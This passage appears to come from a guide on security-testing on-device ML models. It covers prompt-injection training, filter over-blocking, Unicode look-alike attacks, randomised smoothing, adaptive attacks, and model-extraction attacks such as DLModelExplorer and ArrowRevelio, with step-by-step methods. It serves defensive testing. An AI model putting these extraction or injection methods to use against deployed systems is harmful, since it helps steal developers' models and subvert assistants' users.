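To get stronger training attacks, the team ran an automated loop of attacker, target and judge against the model under training, and kept the best of 240 attempts. If each attempt takes one call to each of the three, a single training example takes about 720 calls. The team released its attacks so that other developers can train on them without repeating the search.

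Attacks on the resulting model, which is based on Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks when the attacker had 800 attempts at each, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The Qwen-based model showed no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

These are strong results, but they don't carry over directly to phones. The model has 27 billion weights, about eight times as many as the larger of the two original Gemini Nano models. The main tests also assume that the attacker can't see the weights. Chen and colleagues argue that gradient-based attacks produce unreadable text that a simple filter can catch, and they report better resistance to two white-box attacks. An attacker with a copy of an on-device model could look for text that both fools the model and passes the filter, so developers should test the model and filter together, with full access to the weights.

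### Overfitting and over-refusal

A model can learn to recognise the attacks in its training data without learning to resist others. *LocalAlign* (2026) found that existing fine-tuned defences worked especially well against attacks similar to those in their training data. In an example from Anthropic, Damianakis and Psounis say that training a model to spot injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text a user had pasted.

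*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that looks for security flaws in code. After fine-tuning on successful attacks, the model largely resisted those hidden in comments and in two other kinds of code that never runs, but attacks that renamed variables became more successful. An attacker who could try every method still succeeded 96.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. The share of real flaws that the model caught in unaltered code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. Testing only the comment attack would have missed both the remaining weakness and the drop in detection.

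Training against varied attacks seems to help. He et al. reward their attacker model for finding kinds of injection that its earlier attacks don't cover. They also train the defended model to check that each action follows from the user's request. On average, six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time against one model trained this way and 3.75% of the time against another.

Input filters can also be too cautious and block harmless requests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that harmless prompts that look malicious increase false alarms in jailbreak detectors. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests will block about 20 of them for every harmful request it receives.

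Defences around the model can also make an agent less useful. Damianakis and Psounis replayed their successful injections against three systems that restrict what an agent may do. Only 2.6% to 8.3% of the injections worked again, though attacks adapted to these defences may succeed more often. The agents' completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. To detect such losses, developers should keep a set of harmless requests that resemble attacks and run it before and after every change.

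### The layers around Gemini Nano

Google combines training with filters in Gemini Nano, the language model that Android supplies to apps. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, describe the arrangement:

- Google trains all Gemini models, including Nano, to take safety into account.
- Google adapts the model to a particular app with a LoRA adapter. Where applicable, it includes safety data for that app's use in the adapter's training, so that fine-tuning doesn't weaken the original safeguards.
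- Filters check both the prompt and the model's response before the app receives the result.

A stolen copy keeps its safety training but runs without the filters, so the filters mainly protect people who use the app as intended.

Zhang and Couque say the filters work without any loss in quality, but they give no figures for attacks blocked or harmless requests refused. In its developer documentation, Google tells developers to assess and test for the risks of their own use even with the layers in place, because each app has its own standard for safe content. Google also recommends rechecking prompt quality with each version of Gemini Nano, and repeating the safety tests at the same time would be sensible.

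### Cleaning up the input

Some attacks depend on characters or values that the model doesn't need in its input. Input normalisation removes or replaces them before the model processes the input. Agyemang and colleagues propose it for Apple's message filter, which accepts invisible characters, but they call the proposal a hypothesis and didn't test it.

The proposal should work against zero-width spaces, because if the software removes every character the attacker inserted, the model receives the original message and gives its original label. Testers still need to check whether the list of characters is complete and whether removing them damages real messages. Removal could damage messages that use zero-width joiners, which affect how letters combine in Hindi and other Indian languages and hold together emoji such as a family of four. A filter for India could remove joiners between Latin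 letters and leave them elsewhere.

Look-alike letters need a different method. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines a compatibility folding that turns variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones, but it doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a" because they are different letters. Agyemang and colleagues suggest a detector based on Unicode's published list of confusable characters. Converting every Cyrillic letter would garble genuine Russian messages, so the software could convert letters only in words that mix alphabets. An attacker could evade this by choosing words that can be spelled entirely with look-alikes, so testers should try that too.

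Range checks can help protect models that take tables of numbers. Software can reject a battery level of 500%, or fall back on a safe default when half the values are missing. One of Apple's speech models already rejected all-zero inputs during the Core ML tests. Range checks stop impossible values but not plausible false ones, such as a battery level of 40% when the true figure is 80%.

Developers sometimes blur or compress pictures to remove what an attacker added. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested six such methods on 500 pictures. When the attacker's changes were smallest, the best method restored the right label on 52% of pictures for ResNet50, a fairly large network, but on only 26% for MobileNetV2, which is designed for phones. With larger changes, MobileNetV2's recovery rate fell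 below 9%.

On a third network, EfficientNetB0, no method recovered more than 0.6% of the labels. The recovery rate barely changed with the size of the attack, which may mean the test prepared the pictures incorrectly. The MobileNetV2 figures are therefore safer to rely on. All these figures come from tests that favoured the defence, because the attack was single-step FGSM and was not designed to counter the clean-up.

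Mukta and colleagues suggest using the same methods to detect attacks instead, by comparing the model's outputs before and after the clean-up. They argue that blurring often changes the output for clean pictures but rarely for attacked ones. However, their data show only that attacked pictures rarely returned to the right label, and some may have moved from one wrong label to another. Their proposed rule also flags pictures as attacked when the output changes a lot, but by their own account those pictures would mostly be clean.

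### Randomised smoothing on a phone's budget

Unlike the defences above, randomised smoothing guarantees that even a determined attacker will fail, provided the change to the input is small enough. The phone runs the model many times on copies of the input, each with different random noise, and takes the most common label. The noise masks a small change by the attacker, so the change can shift the vote only slightly. The model also has to train on noisy images, and the method may use 1,000 predictions for each input, as Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

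If the noise has standard deviation σ, the label is safe from any change with an ℓ2 distance below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the low end of a confidence interval for how often the model gives the winning label under noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Even if every run agrees, p stays below 100%, so the number of runs limits the radius. The table assumes σ = 0.25, colour values from 0 to 1, 95% confidence, and that every run gives the label picked beforehand in a few separate runs.

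| Runs per input | Largest provable radius | Time at 13 ms per run | Time at 390 ms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.13 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| 100 | 0.47 | 1.3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 13 seconds | 6.5 minutes |

Apple's message filter takes about 13 milliseconds to process an ordinary text on the virtual iPhone. Mukta and colleagues measured 390 milliseconds for MobileNetV2 on a cloud computer's CPU. A phone's neural processor could be much faster, but energy use still rises roughly in proportion to the number of runs. A hundred runs might be acceptable for an occasional identity check, but not for every frame of a video.

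The guarantee also covers only small changes. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which exceeds the largest radius in the table. A change of 0.69 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture alters each colour value by less than half a step, while attackers in the tests above could alter each value by four or eight steps. Adding noise to pixel values also has no direct equivalent for text. For most phone apps, adversarial training is more practical, although it provides no guarantee.

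### Why defences look stronger than they are

A defence can stop the attacks in its developer's tests without making the model much harder to fool. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients noisy, flat or misleading but leaves the model's weaknesses in place. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine papers on adversarial defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking.

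Testers can look for signs of masking. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), one possible sign is that FGSM, a single-step attack, finds changes that multi-step attacks miss. This may have happened in Deng and colleagues' study of Android apps. Another sign is that an attack still fails when it is allowed to change the picture enough to replace it entirely.

Weak attacks have a similar effect. An attack may take too few steps or start only from the original picture. *On Adaptive Attacks* reports that starting from several random points can raise the success rate by 10% or more. For language models, the weak attack is often a fixed list of prompts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that such a list never adjusts to the defence.

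He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for some phones. For the most successful attack of each type against each defence, the success rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this gap comes from the choice of test cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the team had picked as vulnerable.

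Reusing the same test set also makes a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate of 10%. If the developer tests every version on 100 attacks and keeps the best, that version's measured attack success rate will typically be about 5%, purely by chance.

Held-out attacks guard against this, provided the developer uses them only once, after choosing the final version. They should include whole methods that the model never trained on, not just new wordings of familiar ones. In one such test, *ToolHazard* (2026) trained a model on three injection strategies and attacked it with three others. The success rate of the unfamiliar attacks fell from 37.2% to 26.9%, so the resistance carried over only partly.

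Held-out attacks don't take the defence into account, so testers also need adaptive attacks. For example, a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" copies a picture at several resolutions, adds random noise and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the original test was reliable. They rebuilt the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack should have found all of these examples, but it found only 60%.

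They then designed an attack specifically for the defence. They replaced its unusual rule for combining predictions with a simple average, which gave clearer gradients, and used the resulting pictures against the real defence. They also took more steps and averaged the gradients over many random draws, so that the noise mostly cancelled out. Accuracy fell to about 11%. The test used only 100 pictures, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval is about 19%, far below the original figure.

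An earlier version of the attack also had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. The attackers now save the altered pictures to disk, and a separate program tests those files against the original defence and data. Testers can use the same program to confirm that every change stays within the budget.

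## Protecting the model file and its execution

Adversarial training and input filters make a model harder to fool, but they don't stop anyone from copying its file or rewriting its weights. Developers need other protections for that, and each one blocks only some of the simulated attacks.

### Encryption and integrity checks

Encryption takes little time and protects against the simplest theft, in which a tester unpacks the app and opens the model file. It doesn't stop the memory capture that Sun and colleagues used. A developer can make this capture harder by decrypting one layer at a time and erasing it after use, so that memory never holds the whole model at once. But an attacker who monitors a full run can still collect the layers one by one.

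Encryption hides a file but doesn't necessarily reveal that someone has altered it. That takes a signed integrity check:

1. The developer computes the hash of the finished model file.
2. The developer signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the company.
3. Before loading the model, the phone hashes the file it has and uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches.

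An attacker who edits the weights changes the hash, and can't sign the new one without the private key.

Agyemang and colleagues found no such check on Apple's individual model files. They argue that a hash check at load time would have caught all their weight edits with little overhead. They didn't time one, but a simple calculation supports their claim for small models. At 1 gigabyte a second, a reasonable assumption for a recent phone, hashing the Indian-English message filter would take about 1.5 milliseconds, while loading one of Apple's message filters for the first time took between 21 and 384 milliseconds on their virtual iPhone. Hashing Chrome's 4.27 GB language model would take more than four seconds, so the developer of a model that size would do better to hash it in blocks and check each block as the software reads it.

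A signed hash check may not catch the edits, because the team made them on a jailbroken phone, and an attacker with that much control could also disable the check. A signed hash is most useful for models outside the sealed system volume, such as separate downloads, because an attacker may be able to replace one of those files without controlling the software that checks it.

Models that learn on the phone complicate signing. Eleven of the 1,137 Apple artifacts have a flag that lets the phone retrain them. Apple can sign the version it ships but not the weights the phone learns later. The phone would have to sign those itself, with a key held in secure hardware.

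A valid signature shows who issued a file, but the file may still be unsafe. If an attacker plants a backdoor before release, the developer signs it with the rest of the model. The hand-gesture model that crashed Apple's software was also an authentic Apple file. The software kept reading weights past the end of the file. Agyemang and colleagues recommend checking that every block of weights lies inside the file before using it. Testers of a signed model should try changing one byte, substituting an older signed version, and swapping the file after the software checks the signature but before it loads the model.

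### Obfuscation

Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand without changing its outputs. ModelObfuscator, a tool for .tflite files, gives each operation a random name, moves the weights out of the model file and into the program code, and adds decoy layers and connections. This counters attacks that parse the file, including conversion with tools like REOM. Huang and colleagues report that it adds about 1% to running time, about 20% to memory use and 3.2 to 59.8 MB to package size.

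*DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that this obfuscation does little to protect a model while it runs. The runtime must still load the right weights for each operation, even if the operation has been renamed. The paper's attack tool, DLModelExplorer, traces which function handles each renamed operation and saves the weights as that function loads them. To find decoy operations, it makes each operation in turn copy its input to its output and checks whether the model's final output changes. If it doesn't, the operation is a decoy. The tool then works out what the real operations do from their inputs and outputs. The attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model and recovered 98.76% of the weights in ten obfuscated models.

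The team then designed a defence, DynaMO, against its own attack. DynaMO multiplies the weights of one layer by a secret number and divides those of a later layer by the same number. Suppose a signal passes through weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which multiply it by 0.24 in total. With a secret number of 0.5, the phone stores 0.2 and 1.2, which also multiply it by 0.24. The program never restores the original weights, so an attacker has no restoring step to intercept. Decoy layers can take part in the scaling too, so removing one changes the model's output.

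| Average over ten models | No protection | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights recovered by the attack | not tested | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Memory used | 58.4 MB | 72.8 MB | 74.8 MB |
| Time per input on a phone | 73.9 ms | 74.3 ms | 74.8 ms |

DynaMO uses 28.1% more memory than an unprotected model but only about 3% more than ModelObfuscator, on which it builds. The timings come from models with 20 decoy layers, while the security test used up to 30, so the models in the security test may run slightly slower than the timings show.

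The drop to 52.52% probably overstates the protection. The test counts a weight as recovered only if it matches the original, so recovering 0.2 instead of 0.4 counts as a failure. But an attacker who copies all the scaled weights and decoys has a network that produces the same outputs as the original. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the network their attack recovered still worked as a whole.

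Other tools replace the model file with generated program code, which an attacker would have to decompile. Testers should judge any of these methods by running the stolen copy, because it can work well even if its weights match the original poorly.

### Tying a model to its app

A developer can also make the model useless outside its own app. MMGuard, as Huang and colleagues describe it, alters the model so that its weights work only with a key derived from the app's signature. Without the key, a copied model gives poor predictions. MMGuard also hashes the model at start-up and stops the app if the file has changed.

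This defends against both theft from the package and the repackaging attack in DeepPayload, since an attacker who alters an app has to sign it with a different key. The checks added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up time, an increase of 50% to 69%. Users might not mind that delay in an app they open once a day, but they would notice it in a camera app. Automatic protection worked on 37 of 43 apps, and most of the failures involved unsupported models or operations.

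This protection is vulnerable because the app makes the key and checks the hash on the attacker's phone. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can reverse-engineer, repackage or monitor the code that does this. A tool like DeMistify, which runs the model inside the genuine app, might not need to defeat the check, because the signature is still valid. Testers should therefore attack the code that performs the check as well as the model.

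### Running the whole model in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) defends against attacks that read or change the model in memory, but a large model is hard to fit into one. Keeping the weights in secure memory all the time leaves less memory for other apps, while loading them only when needed makes the user wait.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, address this for language models on Arm's TrustZone. Their system expands secure memory when the model runs and restores the weights in stages, so it can compute with the first layers while later ones load. Secure and ordinary software take turns on the neural processor, with only a small driver inside the TEE. Huang and colleagues report that the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than without the TEE, and generating the rest took 1.3% to 4.9% longer.

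Other researchers report far higher overhead. Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRO*, report that inference in a TEE takes 112 times as long as normal, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) says it is impractical to run an entire state-of-the-art language model in an enclave. The difference probably depends mostly on whether the TEE can use an accelerator. Many designs assume that it has only the CPU, while TZ-LLM gives it the neural processor. *ASGARD* also gives the TEE an accelerator, using virtualization instead of TrustZone, and reports almost no slowdown.

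Availability is a bigger obstacle for most app developers. Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack a widely adopted way to run a model in a TEE without special work for each model format, framework and chip. Research prototypes are also hard to reuse. Nayan and colleagues list six device-level defences for models, most of which use TEEs, but could reproduce only three.

Black-box queries and side-channel attacks may still work against a model in a trusted execution environment, so testers should repeat both after moving a model into one.

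### Splitting the model

If the whole model won't fit in the TEE or would run too slowly there, the developer can shield only part of it. TensorShield identifies the blocks of weights that matter most to an attacker and keeps only those inside the TEE. Huang and colleagues report that it protects a model nearly as well as full shielding and runs up to 25.35 times faster than earlier TEE-based methods. The developer first has to measure the model on the target hardware, which takes between 23 minutes and an hour and 25 minutes.

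Fine-tuned language models have an obvious place to split, because their small adapters contain what the developer added to a public model. But passing data between the adapters and the main processor takes time. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this delay by shielding only the adapters that would help a thief most.

An attacker may be able to replace the part of the model hidden in the trusted execution environment (TEE) by starting with the exposed weights, filling the gaps from the public parent model, and training the result on a small number of the protected model's answers. A tester should try this attack and compare the rebuilt model's accuracy with that of a model trained on the answers alone. If the exposed weights give the attacker no advantage, the developer has put enough of the model in the TEE.

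### Disguised weights and the ArrowMatch attack

The TEE can instead disguise the weights and send all the heavy matrix multiplication to a fast, untrusted chip. In a typical scheme, the TEE multiplies each column of a weight matrix by a secret number and shuffles the columns. The fast chip multiplies the input by the disguised matrix. The TEE then puts the results back in order and divides by the secret numbers, which takes far less work than the matrix multiplication.

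Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) broke this approach in *Game of Arrows*. A vector has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Multiplying it by a positive number changes only its length, and shuffling the columns changes only their positions in the matrix. Fine-tuning a public model also barely changes the directions. For example, a public column (3, 4), its private version (3.1, 4) and the disguised version (6.2, 8) all point in almost the same direction.

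The ArrowMatch attack compares the direction of every disguised column with that of every column in the public model and pairs the closest ones. It then adjusts the columns' lengths and trains briefly on a small number of the protected model's answers. Across five published disguises, it was more than 98% accurate. The stolen models did 1.67 times as well as those from a black-box attack, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection.

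The paper also proposes a repair, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. It adds a multiple of one secret vector v to each column w:

w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ are secret and differ for each column, and the TEE shuffles the columns afterwards. If the fast chip returns x·w′ᵢ for an input x, the TEE recovers the true result with

x·wᵢ = (x·w′ᵢ − qᵢ(x·v)) ÷ pᵢ

It has to calculate x·v only once for all the columns, so the correction takes little computation. ArrowMatch did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than against a model entirely inside the TEE. On a computer with Intel's SGX, a TEE for PCs and servers, inference was 2.83 times faster than with full shielding. The disguise added 46% to the inference time of the same split without a disguise. Wang and colleagues didn't report phone timings among these results, so a developer would need to repeat the measurements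 on the target device.

The attack led directly to a defence by showing exactly what information earlier methods of disguising the model left exposed. The new method hides that information, but the team tested the defence mainly against the same attack.

### How ArrowCloak failed

A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio, which exploits the fact that every column receives a multiple of the same v. For example, if v affects only the third number, the columns (3, 4, 1) and (4, −3, 2) might be disguised as (3, 4, 51) and (4, −3, −18). An attacker who ignores the third number is left with (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are still easy to tell apart. Real columns have hundreds of numbers, so ignoring one direction loses very little information.

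In a real matrix, v can point anywhere, so the attacker first has to find it:

1. Subtract the average column from every disguised column, then use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most. The strongest direction is almost exactly that of v.
2. Remove that direction from both the disguised and the public columns.
3. Pair the remaining columns by direction, using each column once.
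4. Estimate pᵢ and the size of the added vector for each pair, and undo the disguise.

The estimated direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees in the three models where the team measured it. The attack matched 99.92% to 100% of columns across six models. Three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack needed no answers from the protected model and took about 12 seconds on BERT-base, a language model with 768 numbers per column in many of its layers.

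Wang and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security, linking it to Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and use as a basis for encryption. The argument needed a proof that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak's equation in the form of a Learning with Errors problem, but a problem can have that form and still be easy. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by building a test model that met the main statistical conditions in Wang's paper and showing that ArrowRevelio still matched 99.9% of the model's columns.

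The natural next repair is to add a mixture of several secret vectors to each column. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, using a task with two possible answers. The table's last column gives the TEE's correction work as a share of the work of doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

| Secret vectors | Answers that match the original model | TEE correction work |
|---|---|---|
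| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 vectors, the stolen model does no better than guessing, but the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the fast chip. This comparison counts operations and doesn't measure running time. Still, it suggests that this kind of disguise can hardly be secure while also saving the TEE much work.

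ArrowRevelio needs the public model from which the developer started. It matched only 0.09% of columns when given a different GPT-2 model as the reference. A company that trains its own model and never publishes the original is therefore much less exposed. A company that fine-tunes a public model should assume the attacker can identify that public model.

Researchers are still proposing new ways to disguise model weights. Xiong and colleagues report that LoRO (low-rank obfuscation) raises latency to only 1.49 times normal. It is an obvious next target for ArrowRevelio, which exploits low-rank structure, but Liu and colleagues attacked only ArrowCloak and its extension. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes existing disguises as either secure and slow or fast and insecure, and offers its own as a solution. Testers should attack new disguises using all the disguised weights at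 once, because checking columns one at a time would have missed the flaw in ArrowCloak.

### Android's on-device AI seal

In October 2026 Google announced a protected area in Android for personal AI assistants. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) calls it the on-device AI seal, or AISeal. It uses a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, to run a virtual machine whose memory Android can't read. This is meant to keep personal data secret even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system.

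The seal now mainly isolates data. An assistant may build an index of the user's emails, messages and calendar, and the seal can hold that index in an encrypted database. Google currently uses its AppSearch software for this, but phone makers can substitute their own.

The language model doesn't run inside the seal yet. Ang and Jiang say this will come through "future integrations with AICore", the Android service that runs Gemini Nano for apps. They also describe agents that would search the database, run the model and release only the final answer. Until then, developers can't rely on the seal to protect a model's weights or the text it is processing.

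The finished design would protect against an attacker who reads the phone's memory, but not against prompt injection, because the model would still read the user's emails inside the protected environment. Testers will need to plant instructions in the protected data and check every output that leaves that environment.

### Watermarks as evidence after theft

A watermark helps a model's owner show that another model is a copy, but it doesn't prevent copying. THEMIS, as Huang and colleagues describe it, changes selected weights so that the model gives prearranged answers to certain secret inputs. The owner can then test a suspected copy by sending it those inputs, without seeing its weights.

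Suppose the model has ten classes and the owner tries 20 secret inputs. An unrelated model that guessed at random would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching 16 or more of the prearranged answers. A real model's mistakes aren't random, so the owner should also try the inputs on several unrelated models and report how many answers match.

THEMIS watermarked the models in 327 of 403 Android apps (81%). It failed on apps that resisted repackaging or used unknown decryption functions. Developers watermarking their own models before release wouldn't face either obstacle, so the 81% is a better measure of how well THEMIS works on other companies' finished apps. The loss of accuracy matters more to developers. It reached 12.76% when the tool had no labelled data, which would be too much for most products.

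A thief may also damage the evidence that a model was stolen. Huang and colleagues warn that converting the model to another format, or changing its inputs and outputs inside a new app, can preserve its normal predictions while disturbing its responses to the secret inputs used to identify it. Testers can measure this by converting, quantizing and retraining a marked copy, then running the secret inputs again.

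Watermarks can also prevent unauthorised use of a hardware maker's chips. *AttestLLM* (2025) puts a watermark in a language model's internal values and checks it inside a TEE, so that only approved models can run on a company's hardware. This does not protect the model's developer from theft.

### The model has to run somewhere on the device

These protections must all let the phone produce the model's real answers, so they can move the useful information somewhere harder to reach but can't remove it from the device. Encrypted weights are eventually decrypted, obfuscated layers still combine into the original function, and a TEE holds either the true weights or the secrets needed to correct disguised ones.

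Nayan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined health app. If the developer encrypts the model, the attacker reads it from memory. If the developer then moves it into a TEE, the attacker watches the traffic between the TEE and the rest of the phone. If the developer scrambles that traffic, the attacker queries the model and trains an imitation on its answers. Wang and colleagues accept that the most their kind of defence can do is restrict attackers to this last method, since it would also work on a model that never left the owner's server.

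Homomorphic encryption allows a phone to compute with weights that stay encrypted throughout, but it is often too slow for language models, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. The answer also comes out encrypted. If the phone holds the decryption key, an attacker who finds it can decrypt the weights as well. Keeping the key on a server instead means the feature no longer works offline.

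## From test findings to a release decision

After a successful attack, the developer has to confirm it, judge how much it matters, find the cause, fix it and check the fix, often with a launch date already set. Testing makes the product safer only if the developer does these steps well.

### Following one finding

Suppose a company makes a filter that runs on phones and hides texts it classifies as scams. A tester reports that a fake bank alert gets past the filter when the sender replaces some letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. The figures in this example are invented.

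A second tester tries to reproduce the attack on the release build, using an ordinary phone and only the written record. They also send the message without the look-alike letters. If the filter misses that version too, the letters aren't the cause. They then restore the original letters one at a time to find the fewest substitutions that still get the message past the filter. If the attack works only on some tries, the team records how often it works instead of closing the report.

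Next the team rates severity by the harm a successful attack does, the access it needs and the number of people it could reach. Many software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score covers harm and access but not how many devices have the flaw or how often an attack works, so testers of on-device models need to record those two figures separately. The table applies these three criteria to two findings on Apple's models and two hypothetical ones. The priorities are judgements, and another product might justify different ones.

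| Finding | Harm | Access needed | Scale | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters change a message filter's label | An advertisement passes as a transactional message | Ability to send a text | Every phone with the same file | Medium |
| Edited weights change a suggestion model's output | Poor suggestions | A jailbroken phone | One phone at a time | Low |
| An edited face check accepts the wrong person (hypothetical) | Bank fraud | The fraudster's own phone | Many of the bank's customers | High |
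| A planted email makes an assistant send a private file (hypothetical) | Loss of private data | Ability to send an email | Every user of the assistant | High |

Some teams score each question from 1 to 5 and multiply the results, which can mislead. A disastrous flaw that almost nobody can reach might score 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, slightly less than the 27 for a flaw that scores 3 on everything. Writing down the reasons and letting a person set the priority is better. The flaw in the hypothetical scam filter gets a high priority because anyone can send a text and a victim could lose their savings.

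To find the cause, the team changes one part of the system at a time. If the filter catches the message after software replaces the look-alike letters with ordinary ones, the weakness is in input handling. If the trained model catches it but the release build doesn't, converting the model for release caused the weakness. If the scam score fell only from 0.75 to 0.68 and the app hides messages above 0.70, the threshold may matter more than the model.

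The cause of a failure helps determine where to fix it. Blocking only the exact message the tester sent would let the team close the report, but it would protect almost nobody. Converting look-alike letters to standard ones handles a whole class of disguises without changing the model's weights, but catching scams that use new wording requires retraining. The app could also disable links in texts from unknown senders, which would limit the damage however the model classifies them.

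In 2024, Apple retrained its on-device language model to fix its tendency to answer questions or follow instructions in a text it was supposed to summarise. Apple's larger server model didn't have this problem, so Apple used it to write proper summaries of such texts and added the summaries to the smaller model's training data. Apple gave no figures for how often the smaller model failed before or after the retraining.

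The team then adds the case to a regression suite, a set of tests it runs on every new version to check that old faults haven't returned. For a model, the suite should store the attack method as well as the message it produced, so that testers can run a fresh search against each version. The suite also needs harmless cases that resemble the attack, such as genuine messages that mix Russian and English. Once a case is in the suite, developers will tune the model against it, so it can no longer serve as a held-out attack.

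Finally, the team runs the whole suite on the new release build, on each kind of chip and at each level of quantization that it ships.

### A result that looks better than it is

Suppose the company retrains its filter on disguised and reworded scams. It tests the old and new versions on 200 attacks of the kinds used in training, 200 held-out attacks and a large set of ordinary messages. These numbers are invented too.

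| Test | Old version | New version | 95% interval for new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks that succeed | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Held-out attacks that succeed | 62 of 200 (31%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 17.3% to 28.8% |
| Clean accuracy | 97% | 96% | depends on the size of the set |

After retraining, the held-out attacks fell by only about a quarter, compared with nine-tenths for the attacks in the first row. The second row is the better guide to what customers will face, because scammers will use whatever still works.

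The 8.5-percentage-point drop in successful held-out attacks is also uncertain. Both versions faced the same 200 attacks, so the team can estimate the improvement more precisely if it kept the result of each attack. Suppose 25 attacks stopped working and 8 that used to fail now succeed. The 95% interval for the improvement is then about 3 to 14 points. If each version had instead faced its own random sample of 200 attacks, the margin of error would be 8.6 points, and the true improvement could be zero. The eight new successes also need investigating, because retraining may have created a weakness.

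Ordinary messages are far more common than attacks, so the one-point loss of clean accuracy can cause more mistakes than the 27-point gain on known attacks prevents. Suppose customers receive a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are disguised scams. The new version makes about 10,000 more mistakes a day on ordinary messages. If the gain on known attacks holds for these scams, it also stops 270 more of them, or one for about every 37 added mistakes. If the smaller gain on held-out attacks holds instead, it stops only 85 more, or one for about every 118 added mistakes.

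Even 118 might be acceptable if most of the mistakes only add a warning to a harmless text, but probably not if the filter hides genuine bank and hospital messages. Either way, the known-attack figure is less than a third of the real one.

The team needs a large test to confirm the one-point loss. About 5,300 ordinary messages for each version would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 96% at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer are usually enough if both versions receive the same messages.

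### Ship, restrict or delay

The company should choose its release thresholds before it sees these results, for the same reason that testers set their success criterion before the first run. Suppose it requires the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate of held-out attacks to be below 15%, and allows clean accuracy to fall by no more than one point. With 200 attacks, the first rule allows at most 20 successes, so the new version fails with 45.

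A version that fails the test may still be worth releasing if the alternative is worse. If the filter is a new feature, the company can delay it without taking anything away from customers. But if an older version is already on their phones, a delay leaves them with a filter that misses 31% of held-out attacks. The company could also restrict the feature, for example by having it attach a warning to a message instead of hiding it, which makes each mistake less harmful.

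In this example, the best course is probably to release the conversion of look-alike letters as soon as it passes its own tests, and to hold back the retrained weights. The team can then train on a wider range of attacks, but it will need new held-out attacks for the next decision. If a manager decides to ship despite a failed threshold, the record should include their reasons and a date for reviewing the decision.

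### Why fixes take longer to reach phones

How long a fix takes to reach phones depends partly on how the model is delivered. Some Apple models change only with the operating system. Agyemang and colleagues also describe some that come in separate packages, which let Apple compare variants, and others that download on demand. A developer who expects to need quick fixes should choose a delivery method that doesn't depend on a system update.

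Even then, many phones will get the update late. Suppose 8% of phones are too old to install it, and each week a quarter of the other phones still unpatched do so. After four weeks, 37% of all phones still have the weakness, and after twelve weeks, 11% do. The 8% that are too old keep the weakness until their owners replace them. Old software can stay in use for years. The iOS 12.5.8 image that Agyemang and colleagues examined alongside iOS 26 still contains five compiled models.

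Fixing one model can also create work for other companies. Apple (2025) explains in the technical report on its second generation of language models that each adapter an app developer trains for the on-device model works with only one version of it. If Apple changes the base model to fix a weakness, every developer with an adapter has to train a new one and should test that one too.

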